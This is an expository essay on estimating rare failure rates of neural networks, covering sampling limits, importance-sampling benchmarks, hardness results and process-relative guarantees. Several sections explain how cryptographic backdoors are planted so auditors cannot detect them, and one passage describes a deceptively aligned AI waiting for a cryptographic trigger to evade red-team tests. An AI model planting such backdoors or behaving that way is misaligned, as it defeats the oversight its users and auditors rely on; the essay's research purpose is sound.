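# Estimating rare failures of neural networks when the training process is known

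## What it means to estimate a rare failure, and what a guarantee says

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step until the network does well on average over a large collection of examples. A network that does well on average can still fail badly on a few inputs. Tail-risk estimation is the attempt to quantify the chance that a trained network fails badly, even when failures are so rare that nobody has observed one.

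The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, an essay from a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, illustrates the problem with an AI engineering assistant. The assistant is a network M that receives a project description x and returns a suggested action M(x). A distribution D describes which project descriptions arrive and how often. A catastrophe detector C inspects the action and returns 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm, and 0 otherwise. With θ for the weights of M, the quantity of interest is the failure probability:

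p(θ) = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], for x drawn from D.

An estimator, G, is an efficient algorithm that takes the weights and outputs a number that should be close to p(θ).

The usefulness of p(θ) depends on C and D. The Alignment Research Center says it does not know how to build a satisfactory detector C. Its default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system examine the stronger system's suggestions with extra time and tests, but p(θ) would then leave out any harmful action that the weaker system has no chance of recognising. The choice of D matters as much, because an accurate estimate of p(θ) may still be a poor guide to real use if the inputs there look different from D. For example, D can be the procedure of a red team, a group that tries to provoke failures. In that case p(θ) is the chance that one of the team's attempts succeeds, even if none has so far. The arguments that follow take C and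 D as given and concern only whether anyone can compute p(θ).

### What sampling costs

The obvious way to estimate p(θ) is to draw N inputs from D, run the network on each and compute the fraction that C flags. If the true failure rate is one in a billion, the chance that a million samples contain no failures is (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or about 99.9%. From a million samples with no failures, we can conclude only, at 95% confidence, that p(θ) is below roughly 3/N = 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is three thousand times the true rate. Yet a service that answers a billion queries a day would fail this way about once a day.

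Seeing one failure with 95% probability takes about three billion samples. Measuring the rate takes many more. The typical relative error of the sampled fraction is about 1/√(pN), so getting it down to 10% requires N = 100/p, or a hundred billion samples. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that reliably estimating how often a model reproduces its training text almost exactly also takes orders of magnitude more samples than detecting it once.

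### Two kinds of error, and the reach of a promise

An additive guarantee bounds the difference between the estimate and the true failure probability, |G(θ) − p(θ)| ≤ ε. A relative guarantee bounds that difference as a fraction of the true probability, |G(θ) − p(θ)| ≤ δ · p(θ). The choice matters mainly when the event is rare. With ε = 10⁻⁶, for example, an estimator that ignores the network and always outputs zero satisfies the additive bound for every network that fails on fewer than one in a million inputs.

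A relative bound with δ below 1 rules out that trick, since an estimate of zero is off by 100% whenever p(θ) is positive. But such a bound is hard to meet. If no input triggers a failure, the estimate must be exactly zero, so the estimator has to determine whether any failing input exists. An intermediate guarantee would be enough for many purposes, such as distinguishing a rate above 10⁻⁶ from one below 10⁻⁹. For example, the Alignment Research Center has in mind detecting deceptively aligned systems, which behave well in training so that they can cause harm later. Such a system would occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity to cause harm. The group expects these mistakes to be far more frequent than accidental catastrophes from a benign system, so a rough estimate could distinguish the two.

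Guarantees also differ in which networks they cover. A worst-case guarantee holds for every θ, including one that an adversary designed to defeat the estimator. An average-case guarantee bounds the error on average, or with high probability, over θ drawn from a stated distribution. This draw determines which network is being evaluated, and is separate from the draw of x from D that defines p(θ). A guarantee that holds for 99.9% of networks allows arbitrarily bad estimates on the remaining 0.1%, however rare failures are within each network.

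### What goes into a training run

Training is an algorithm T that takes a dataset z and a random seed s and outputs weights θ = T(s, z). The seed contains all the random bits that the run uses, including those that set the initial weights and shuffle the data. A second run with the same s and z therefore gives the same θ, at least on hardware that rounds arithmetic the same way each time.

At each step of the run, T takes a batch of data, computes how small changes to the weights would alter the network's error on that batch, and moves the weights in a direction that reduces the error. The training transcript, τ, records every intermediate weight setting, batch and update. A run of 100,000 steps passes through 100,000 weight settings, so τ is much larger than θ. Anyone who has T, s and z can regenerate τ by running the training again. The final weights alone do not determine τ, because different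 runs can end with the same weights.

### Terms from cryptography

Cryptography supplies much of the evidence on what an estimator can and cannot do. Its results depend on hardness assumptions, under which no efficient algorithm solves certain problems.

An algorithm is *efficient* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Cryptographers measure that size by a security parameter n, such as the length of a key in bits. Trying all 2ⁿ keys is not efficient. A probability is *negligible* if, for every fixed k, it is below 1/nᵏ once n is large enough.

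Two distributions are *computationally indistinguishable* if every efficient test has only a negligible advantage in telling them apart. A test takes one sample and outputs yes or no, and its advantage is the difference between its probabilities of outputting yes under the two distributions. Computationally indistinguishable distributions may still be very different mathematically.

A *pseudorandom generator* is an efficiently computable function g that stretches a short random string into a longer one, say from n bits to 2n, so that no efficient test can distinguish the result from 2n truly random bits. At most 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ possible long strings are outputs of g, so a truly random long string is almost never one of them. No efficient algorithm can therefore reliably decide whether a given long string y equals g(x) for some x, since it could then be used to distinguish outputs of g from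 random strings.

A *digital signature* scheme uses two keys. The holder of the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Without the private key, no efficient algorithm can forge a valid signature on a new message, even given many genuine signatures. The checking program therefore accepts inputs that outsiders cannot find, which makes it useful for building undetectable backdoors. An undetectable backdoor is a planted rule that changes a model's output on secret triggers and that no efficient test can reveal without the key.

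*Obfuscation* rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but its text reveals as little as possible about how. The most relevant version here is indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes the rewritten versions of any two programs of equal size and equal behaviour computationally indistinguishable. A network's weights are in effect a program text, so obfuscation could hide how the network works from an estimator that reads them.

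### Where estimation methods stand

In an early experimental comparison, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used a countable event in place of catastrophe, namely a language model outputting a chosen target token. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every possible next token a score, called its logit. Wu and Hilton had the model always output the token with the highest logit, and asked how often that would be the target token on inputs from a specified distribution. They used eight distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters and jumbled Python tokens ending in a colon. The models were transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with one, two or four layers.

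For each distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model. For a token with a true probability of 10⁻⁷, plain sampling would need about 150 times that many runs, on average, to produce the token once.

The importance-sampling methods draw inputs from a different distribution that makes the target more likely, then weight each input that produces the target by the ratio of its probability under D to its probability under the new distribution. One method adjusts each token position separately, using gradients of the target's logit. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can exploit interactions between tokens. Activation extrapolation works even if no sampled input produces the target. It records the network's internal activations on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them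 or to the logits, and estimates the rare event's probability from the tail. The simpler of its two variants fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part as if the two were independent, which turns n real samples into n² synthetic ones.

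According to the Alignment Research Center's summary of the experiments, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, both versions of importance sampling beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat the bell curve, which was barely better than the best constant guess. Of the two versions, the position-by-position method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones.

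That ranking is less reliable than it appears. The error measure, the Itakura–Saito loss, is infinite when an estimate is zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted using the true probabilities, which nobody assessing a real network has. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the benchmark with a loss that stays finite at zero. They found that both importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate. Their own method, which moves a population of activations towards the target in stages, beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition when errors in log space counted equally in both directions. It did worse under the Itakura–Saito loss, which in their formulation gives a loss of about 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for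 a tenfold overestimate. The reference values are also imprecise for the smallest probabilities, because they come from 2³² samples, which contain only about four hits when the true probability is 10⁻⁹.

More fundamentally, importance sampling works only if someone can find failures. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any text into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, so importance sampling gives an estimate of zero. Treating the output as random gives a sensible estimate of that output's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶, with almost no computation.

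Work on full-size language models in 2026 has mostly relied on sampling, and the papers do not all estimate the same probability. Language models usually choose each token at random according to its score, so one query can produce many different answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a freshly sampled answer to a single fixed query c is harmful according to an automated judge. To get p(θ) for a model that samples its answers, one would have to average this probability over queries drawn from D.

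Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the top-scoring token, but to 74% of them at least once when sampled 10,000 times per request. To reduce the sampling needed, Angell and colleagues build an unsafe variant of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, sample from that variant, and reweight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. The estimates match brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples can be enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. Some of the reported estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², but the brute-force check used 10,000 samples per query, so it provides little evidence about the accuracy of estimates much below 10⁻⁴.

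Similar queries can also have very different failure probabilities. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.45 after an innocuous rewording. An average over D can therefore depend heavily on phrasings that nobody thought to test.

Other groups do treat the input as random. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give a new OpenAI model the openings of past conversations and count the misbehaviour directly. This is plain sampling from a realistic input distribution D. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, learn a sampling distribution concentrated on failure-prone inputs and reach relative standard errors of about 1% for error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%.

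In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate artificial prompts from random vectors and approach the rare event through a series of less rare ones. Using 3,700 queries, they estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, runs past 20,000 tokens on about 3.4 in 10,000 such prompts. Plain sampling with the same number of queries would have found about one such case. Changing the small model that defines the prompt distribution moved some of their estimates for other models by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range they could check against direct sampling.

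### Which networks should a guarantee cover?

None of these experiments guarantees anything about the next network. Importance sampling is correct on average over its own random draws, but if the altered distribution almost never produces failing inputs, it usually returns zero, the same estimate it would give for a network that never fails.

Probably no efficient method can guarantee an accurate estimate for every θ. The Alignment Research Center points out that accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary efficiently computable function is at least NP-hard, so it is widely believed to have no efficient solution. Its example is a network that fails exactly when x satisfies a logical formula F, a list of clauses that must all hold, each offering three alternatives. A random input satisfies any one clause with probability 7/8. For a randomly chosen formula with 100 clauses, a reasonable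 estimate of the failure probability is therefore the average, (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million, even though nobody can efficiently tell whether a particular F has any satisfying input. If someone selected F because many inputs satisfy it, the same estimate is far too low. The estimator therefore needs information about how F was chosen.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves an average-case guarantee for simple layered networks whose weights are independent Gaussian random numbers. Its algorithm tracks approximate statistics of the activations from layer to layer instead of running inputs through the network. For wide networks of fixed depth, it reaches a given mean squared error faster than sampling by a factor equal to the width, provided the error target is small enough.

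In one experiment, with a computing budget equivalent to 5,695 samples, the method's relative error stayed under 30% for probabilities near two in a million. Sampling with the same budget does worse than always guessing zero when the probability is below one in 5,695. The theorem does not cover this experiment, because it bounds additive rather than relative error and assumes polynomial activation functions, whereas the rare event was a threshold crossing.

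Networks start training with Gaussian weights, but they are deployed only after training. Wu and colleagues expect that an estimator for trained networks will need the training trajectory. They conjecture that, given the trajectory, reasoning from a network's structure can match any other method, including sampling. A process-relative guarantee would fall between one for all possible weights and one for purely random weights, covering only the weights T(s, z) that a known algorithm produces from a known dataset. It would have to specify whether it holds for every seed or only for most, and whether the estimator can see the seed, the data and the transcript, or only the finished weights.

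## What cryptography rules out when the weights can be anything

A worst-case guarantee has to cover networks that somebody built to be hard to assess, and logical formulas offer the simplest way to build one. In a 3-CNF formula, the kind in the earlier example, each of the alternatives in a clause is a variable or its negation. The Alignment Research Center gives an example with five variables:

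(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅)

There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to set the variables to true or false. Each clause is false for four of these settings, and no setting makes two clauses false, so 12 settings make the formula false and 20 satisfy it. A random setting therefore satisfies it with probability 20/32, or 0.625. Checking all 32 settings is easy, but 300 variables have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ settings, which is too many to check.

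Any such formula can be turned into a network. A threshold unit outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a fixed level, and 0 otherwise. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) includes a proof that layers of threshold units can reproduce any circuit of logic gates. So for every formula F with n variables, some network of modest size fails exactly when its n-bit input satisfies F. If D is the uniform distribution over inputs, p(θ) is the fraction of inputs that satisfy F.

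Suppose an efficient estimator G had a relative error below 100% for every θ. If no setting satisfies F, then p(θ) = 0 and G must output exactly zero. If at least one setting satisfies F, then p(θ) is at least 2⁻ⁿ and G must output a positive number. One run of G would therefore determine whether any setting satisfies F. This problem, 3-SAT, is NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently. Estimating p(θ) with relative error below 100% for arbitrary weights is therefore NP-hard. It remains NP-hard even if G may be off by a factor of a million, because G must still output zero when p(θ) = 0 and a positive number otherwise.

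The problem stays hard even when the estimator only has to tell zero from probabilities much larger than 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose the network reads n bits and the formula uses only √n of them. With 10,000 input bits, the estimator then has to tell zero from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ instead of from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The task is still NP-hard because n is only the square of the number of variables. The difficulty disappears once the smallest positive probability is at least one over some fixed power of n, since sampling can then find the failures.

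Bounding the additive error is easy by comparison. Running the network on ln(2/η)/(2ε²) random inputs is enough to estimate p(θ) to within ε with probability 1 − η. For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, that is about 18,400 runs. This formula does not depend on the number of weights, the number of variables, or who chose the weights.

NP-hardness concerns the worst formulas, so the earlier estimate of 1.6 in a million for a random 100-clause formula is still right on average. That figure assumes that a coin flip decides whether to negate each variable. If the formula instead contains no negations, and each clause names three of 100 variables at random, the average is about 200 in a million, because a setting with more true variables than usual is more likely to satisfy each clause. The Alignment Research Center describes a method that accounts for this by making a separate estimate for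 each possible number of true variables and averaging the results. The method corrects for one kind of bias in how somebody chose the formula, but there can be many other hidden biases.

### A network with at most one planted failure

Cryptography improves on NP-hardness by giving us a way to generate hard networks. NP-hardness does not show how to find a formula that defeats a particular estimator.

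Let g be a pseudorandom generator that stretches k bits to 2k bits, and let y be a string of 2k bits. The network takes a uniformly random k-bit input x, computes g(x), and fails exactly when g(x) = y. After the layers that compute g, a single threshold unit encodes y in its weights, which are +1 where y has a 1 and −1 where y has a 0. The unit's threshold is the number of 1s in y, so the weighted sum reaches it only if g(x) matches y in every position.

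There are two ways to choose y:

- **Random:** draw all 2k bits of y uniformly. The chance that any input produces y is at most 2ᵏ/2²ᵏ = 2⁻ᵏ, so the failure probability is almost surely zero.
- **Planted:** draw a random k-bit input x* and set y = g(x*). The network then fails on x*, so its failure probability is at least 2⁻ᵏ.

If an efficient estimator G were correct to within a factor of two at least two thirds of the time, for each way of choosing y, we could use it to attack g. Given a string z of unknown origin, we would put z into the weights in place of y, run G, and answer "generated" if the estimate is positive.

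If z came from g, the true failure probability is at least 2⁻ᵏ. A correct estimate is then at least half of that, so the test outputs "generated" at least two thirds of the time. If z is truly random, the failure probability is almost certainly zero, and the only estimate within a factor of two of zero is zero. The test then outputs "generated" at most 1/3 + 2⁻ᵏ of the time. Its advantage is therefore at least 1/3 − 2⁻ᵏ, which is not negligible. Building the network takes little time, so the test is efficient. By definition, no efficient test has a non-negligible advantage against a pseudorandom generator, so G cannot exist.

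The same reasoning applies to much cruder estimators. If G's output exceeded some threshold noticeably more often for planted strings than for random ones, that threshold could also be used to tell them apart. So G's outputs must have almost the same distribution in both cases.

For k = 128, the planted failure probability is at least 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. If x* is the only failing input, a service that answers a billion random queries a day would fail about once every 10²⁷ years. Nobody needs protection from a failure that rare, but the example is important because it limits what any method can do by reading weights, even when the only question is whether one failing input exists.

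With k = 30, the planted rate is roughly one in a billion, a rate that people care about. Anyone can try all 2³⁰ inputs, about 1.07 billion of them, so the argument as stated no longer applies, but a quantitative version does. Any estimator for these networks gives an attack on g that takes barely longer to run, so if no attack on g is much faster than trying every input, no estimator is either. At practical failure rates, then, accurate estimates are possible in the worst case but may require a lot of computation.

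*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* describes a similar-looking case with a hash function, where treating the hash as random easily gives a good estimate. This works if the target output has no special connection to any input. In the preimage example, the estimator cannot tell whether y has such a connection, although the person who planted x* knows that it does.

### What makes a backdoor undetectable

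Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir study a buyer who cannot watch the training. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on past applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by altering a few details, such as the last digits of the amount, and could then sell this service to applicants.

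Their definition compares two training algorithms. The clean trainer, Train, takes data and returns a classifier h that labels each input +1 or −1. The backdooring trainer, Backdoor, takes the same kind of data and returns a classifier h̃ together with a secret key. A third algorithm, Activate, takes an input x and the key and returns an input x′, within a fixed distance γ of x, that h̃ gives the opposite label, so h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

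The backdoor is undetectable if, for every data distribution, the classifiers that Train and Backdoor produce are computationally indistinguishable. The strength of this guarantee depends on what a test can access. In black-box undetectability, the test can only submit inputs and read the outputs, while in white-box undetectability it receives the full list of weights and connections.

Even the black-box version requires inputs that trigger the backdoor to be vanishingly rare under the data distribution. Anyone with labelled data can measure a classifier's accuracy, so if Train produces accurate classifiers, Backdoor must too. The preimage example has the same kind of failure, but here somebody can produce it at will.

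### Hiding a trigger behind a digital signature

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a backdoor that uses no cryptography. They split the input's coordinates into n groups and pick a secret n-bit string v. An added part of the network computes whether each group has an odd or even number of non-negative coordinates and compares the n results with v. If all of them match, this part overrides the classifier and outputs the sign of one chosen coordinate. Any fixed input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of matching over random v, so when n is large, testing is very unlikely to trigger the override. But someone who knows v can trigger it and choose the output by flipping the signs of at most n + 1 coordinates.

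But someone who reads the weights can find v and trigger the backdoor. An estimator that reads the weights could also work out how often random inputs match v. The full construction replaces the secret string with a digital signature scheme whose signatures are n bits long. It splits each input into a long message w, a single bit b and an n-bit block σ.

1. Backdoor trains a classifier h in the usual way, then generates a private signing key and a public verification key.
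2. It builds h̃ by adding a circuit that uses the public key to check whether σ is a valid signature on w and b together.
3. If the signature is valid, h̃ outputs +1 when b is 0 and −1 when b is 1. Otherwise it outputs h(x).
4. To activate the backdoor on an input, the key-holder sets b to get the desired output, signs w and b with the private key, and writes the signature into σ.

Activation changes at most n + 1 bits of the input, which is a small change if the input is much longer than a signature.

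Suppose an auditor can query both h and h̃ and wants to find an input on which they disagree. Any such input contains a valid signature, so finding one means forging a signature, which no efficient algorithm can do without the private key. Having all the weights of h̃ does not help, since they contain only the public key. The backdoor is therefore black-box undetectable, meaning that h̃ and h give the same answer to every query an efficient test makes.

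Seeing the backdoor used does not help the auditor. Goldwasser and colleagues call the backdoor non-replicable, meaning that someone who watches the key-holder activate it on many inputs still cannot activate it on a new one. The unforgeability of signatures also guarantees this.

An auditor who reads the weights may still discover that a backdoor exists, because the signature check is a separate component that the construction does not disguise. The auditor would then know that triggers exist but could not produce one. To hide the backdoor even from someone who can read the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues tamper with the random numbers used to train a simpler kind of network. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes later work that uses indistinguishability obfuscation to do this for a broader class of networks.

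With suitable lattice-based signatures, adding the signature check to a network of depth d produces one of depth d or 4, whichever is larger. The buyer also cannot count on further training to remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to turn any network into one that computes the same function and does not change under gradient descent, whatever the loss. This adds one layer and increases the network's size proportionally. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version of the signature backdoor for image classifiers, though checking the trigger adds considerable overhead.

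### Ordinary inputs and chosen inputs

None of this prevents accurate additive estimates on ordinary inputs. In the preimage example, an estimator that always outputs zero has negligible additive error on average, even for planted strings. If many inputs shared the output g(x*), a test could expose g by drawing a fresh random input, which would have a fair chance of producing the same output.

Similarly, the signature backdoor adds almost nothing to p(θ) if someone without the private key can sample efficiently from the distribution D. The chance that a draw from D contains a valid signature must be negligible, because otherwise drawing from D would be a way to forge signatures. Estimates from sampling therefore remain as accurate as they would be for the clean classifier.

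An estimate of p(θ) under ordinary inputs can be correct and still be far too low when the key-holder chooses the inputs. The backdoor causes practically no wrong approvals among the bank's ordinary applications, but it can cause one for every customer who buys the company's service. The bank cannot fix this by changing D, because it would need the private key to generate the altered applications. The Alignment Research Center raises a related problem for AI systems that behave well in testing and plan to cause harm later. Such a system might wait until it sees the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects somebody to solve one day. A red team would have to solve the puzzle itself to include the solution in its tests.

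The signature construction directly rules out finding a trigger, but not estimating how often triggers occur. Someone who recognises the signature check and trusts that the public key is genuine knows that every message has a valid signature. If the last n bits of an input are uniformly random, they therefore form a valid signature with probability at least 2⁻ⁿ.

That reasoning fails if the key may be fake. In Leslie Lamport's 1979 signature scheme, the public key contains two strings for each bit of the message. Each string is the output of a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. A signature reveals the input behind one of the two strings for each bit. If the one-way function is the generator g from the preimage example, no efficient test can distinguish a genuine key from one made of random strings, which almost surely has no valid signatures. An estimator with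 all the weights then cannot determine whether the network has any triggers. Each Lamport key is safe for only one signature, so this version no longer protects against observers who see several activated inputs.

### How secure the assumptions are

The hardness of relative estimation depends on P ≠ NP, the unproven conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than to check. In November 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue, Aaronson (2026) put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

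The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a related assumption, held that solving 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) refuted it with an algorithm that also counts the satisfying settings, and so computes the failure probability of the formula networks exactly. The algorithm's running time is below exponential but not polynomial, so NP-hardness is unaffected. A similar algorithm from OpenAI appears to have no practical effect. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

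The preimage example and the signature backdoor require one-way functions to exist, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Cryptographers can build both pseudorandom generators and secure signatures from any one-way function. If P = NP, no one-way functions exist. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Nicky Mouha, who points out that a proof of P = NP would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice.

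Attacks on particular schemes weaken the argument less, because the signature backdoor works with any secure signature scheme. If one scheme were broken, somebody who wanted to plant a backdoor could use another. In November 2026, an AI system found a quantum algorithm for lattice problems with extra algebraic structure. Two of the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on these problems. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, takes the result to mean that they no longer count as hard for quantum computers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the method is slower than existing attacks at the key sizes in use, and that the company's other new results raise its confidence in lattices without such structure. An attack would have to break every candidate one-way function to remove the obstacle altogether.

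### Who chose the weights

All these constructions assume that whoever chooses the weights can choose any weights, and that the estimator is given only those weights. Someone writing a formula can search for one with an unusual number of satisfying settings and not disclose the search. Someone planting a failure draws x*, computes g(x*) and discards x*. The bank's supplier generates a pair of keys and adds a circuit that ordinary training would not produce.

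Changing either half of this assumption can undo the preimage example. If the supplier must draw y uniformly, then zero is the right answer except with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. If the estimator receives a record that includes x*, it can detect the failure by running the network on x*. The Alignment Research Center bases its hopes for trained networks on the similar observation that training is itself an efficient process, so some efficient process had access to the information that determined the weights.

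## Restating the guarantee for weights that a known process produced

People train a network by picking a training algorithm T, a dataset z and a seed s, which together determine the weights θ = T(s, z). A guarantee can be stricter for some of these choices than for others.

To compare the options, we fix an error bound, such as |G − p(θ)| ≤ δ · p(θ), and call G accurate at θ if its estimate meets the bound. An honest seed is a uniformly random string of r bits, and η is the share of seeds on which G may miss the bound.

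| Guarantee | Fixed in advance | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Nothing | G is accurate at every θ |
| Every trainer | Nothing | For every efficient T and every z, G is accurate at T(s, z) for at least 1 − η of seeds |
| Every dataset | T | For every z, G is accurate at T(s, z) for at least 1 − η of seeds |
| Every seed | T and z | G is accurate at T(s, z) for every s |
| Honest seed | T and z | G is accurate at T(s, z) for at least 1 − η of seeds |
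| Correct on average | T and z | The mean of G over seeds is within the error bound of the mean of p(T(s, z)) |

The worst-case guarantee implies all the others. The every-trainer guarantee implies the every-dataset one, and the every-dataset and every-seed guarantees each imply the honest-seed one. The honest-seed guarantee implies the every-seed one only if η is below 2⁻ʳ, the probability of a single seed. An estimator can be correct on average and still wrong about every network, because its overestimates and underestimates cancel.

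Two toy trainers show that a guarantee for every seed or every dataset can be the same as the worst-case guarantee. The first outputs its seed as the weights, so T(s, z) = s. With honest seeds, it produces random networks much like those for which Wu and colleagues proved their guarantee. But each possible θ has a seed that produces it, so the every-seed guarantee is the worst-case guarantee. The second trainer copies its dataset into the weights, so T(s, z) = z. Here the every-dataset guarantee is the worst-case guarantee, even if the seed is honest.

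The every-trainer guarantee also depends on whether all trainers share one estimator. For any θ, some trainer ignores its inputs and outputs θ, which takes no longer than writing θ down. So if a single G that sees only the weights must work for every efficient T, it must be accurate at every θ. The guarantee is much weaker if each T can have its own estimator, because the estimator for the trainer that outputs θ can have p(θ) built in. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* falls between these two options. It uses one estimator for each network architecture and a separate algorithm for each T that gives the estimator advice.

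### What the estimator sees

An estimator can ignore extra inputs, so a guarantee that is achievable given only θ is still achievable given more. T, s and z are enough to regenerate the transcript τ, so an estimator given all three can do anything it could do given τ, using one more training run.

The reverse can fail. Suppose T takes x* from its seed, computes y = g(x*) as in the preimage example, and stores y in the weights. The transcript then contains y but not x*, and recovering x* from y requires inverting g.

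A clean reference model does not fit into this order. Rerunning T with a new seed produces a second network, but that network is clean only if the old seed, rather than T or z, caused the failure.

Even with full access to T, s and z, the every-dataset guarantee is not achievable for all trainers. If z contains a logical formula and T writes it into the weights, the estimator has no useful information beyond the formula, so estimating p(θ) with a relative error below 100% is still NP-hard. Whoever wrote z may have chosen the formula because many inputs satisfy it, but the training record begins after that choice and does not include it.

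### Estimating from the reference class

The Alignment Research Center argues that an estimate for a hard formula can come from its reference class, meaning all the formulas the same procedure could have produced. Suppose the procedure picks three distinct variables for each of c clauses and flips a coin to decide whether to negate each one.

For any fixed input x, a clause is false only if all three coins go the wrong way, which has probability 1/8. The coins for different clauses are independent, so x satisfies the whole formula with probability (7/8)ᶜ. This is true of every x, so averaging over x shows that the mean of p(θ) over formulas is exactly (7/8)ᶜ. The calculation doesn't require finding a satisfying input or assuming that the clauses of any particular formula hold independently of one another.

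This makes (7/8)ᶜ correct on average. Its accuracy for a single formula depends on the number of clauses per variable. With 100 variables and 100 clauses, the standard deviation of p(θ) across formulas is about half the mean, so the estimate is usually right to within a factor of two. With 200 variables and 1,000 clauses, the mean corresponds to about 160 satisfying settings per formula, but almost every formula has none. A small minority of formulas with enormous numbers of satisfying settings account for nearly all of the mean.

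An estimator that also uses the formula itself can do better. Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, 2026) develop methods for random formulas and similar problems, and compare these problems to untrained networks, whose parameters are random. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, December 2026) reported an estimator for random formulas that beats sampling by a logarithmic factor. They had conjectured that such a speedup is always possible, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. The counterexample leaves open their weaker conjecture, that reasoning from structure can always at least match sampling.

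The reference-class estimate goes wrong when somebody selects the formula. Suppose one variable appears in 20 of 100 clauses and is never negated. Setting it to true satisfies all 20 clauses, while setting it to false leaves each with two alternatives and a 3/4 chance of holding. Averaging the two cases gives about 12 in a million, seven times the original estimate of 1.6 in a million. The Alignment Research Center describes using linear regression to combine such corrections for all the variables. This method has a lower mean squared error over random formulas than the method that only counts true variables, but its estimates can fall below zero or above one.

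Selection can also be harder to spot. Suppose somebody secretly picks a setting x* and keeps only clauses that x* satisfies. For a given input, let q be the chance that it agrees with x* on all three variables in a random clause. The input satisfies each clause with probability 6/7 + q/7. Raising this to the power c, the number of clauses, and averaging over inputs gives the mean failure probability for this procedure. For 200 variables and 1,000 clauses, it is about 10⁻⁴⁸, compared with 10⁻⁵⁸ when the clauses are not selected. Knowing the procedure therefore changes the estimate by ten orders of magnitude, even if x* stays secret.

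A careful reader of the formula could suspect this kind of selection without being told, because x* makes 4/7 of the alternatives true on average, instead of half. In the preimage example, no efficient reader could find a trace of the pseudorandom generator.

### The preimage example with a known process

Recall that the network fails on a k-bit input x exactly when g(x) = y. Assume that g never gives the same output for two different inputs, and that the estimator knows how T chooses y.

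| How T chooses y | Mean of p(θ) | p(θ) for individual networks |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 2⁻²ᵏ | Almost always 0 |
| As g(x*), for a random x* | 2⁻ᵏ | Always 2⁻ᵏ |
| By a fair coin flip between these two methods | About 2⁻ᵏ/2 | 0 or 2⁻ᵏ, about equally often |

If T always plants a failure, the estimator can output 2⁻ᵏ without using the weights. This estimate is exact for every seed, although finding the failing input is as hard as before. If T draws y uniformly, an estimate of zero satisfies the honest-seed guarantee but not the every-seed one, because a few seeds happen to produce a y that is an output of g. The earlier impossibility proof applies to neither case, because it concerns a single estimator that must handle both kinds of network when the kind is not specified.

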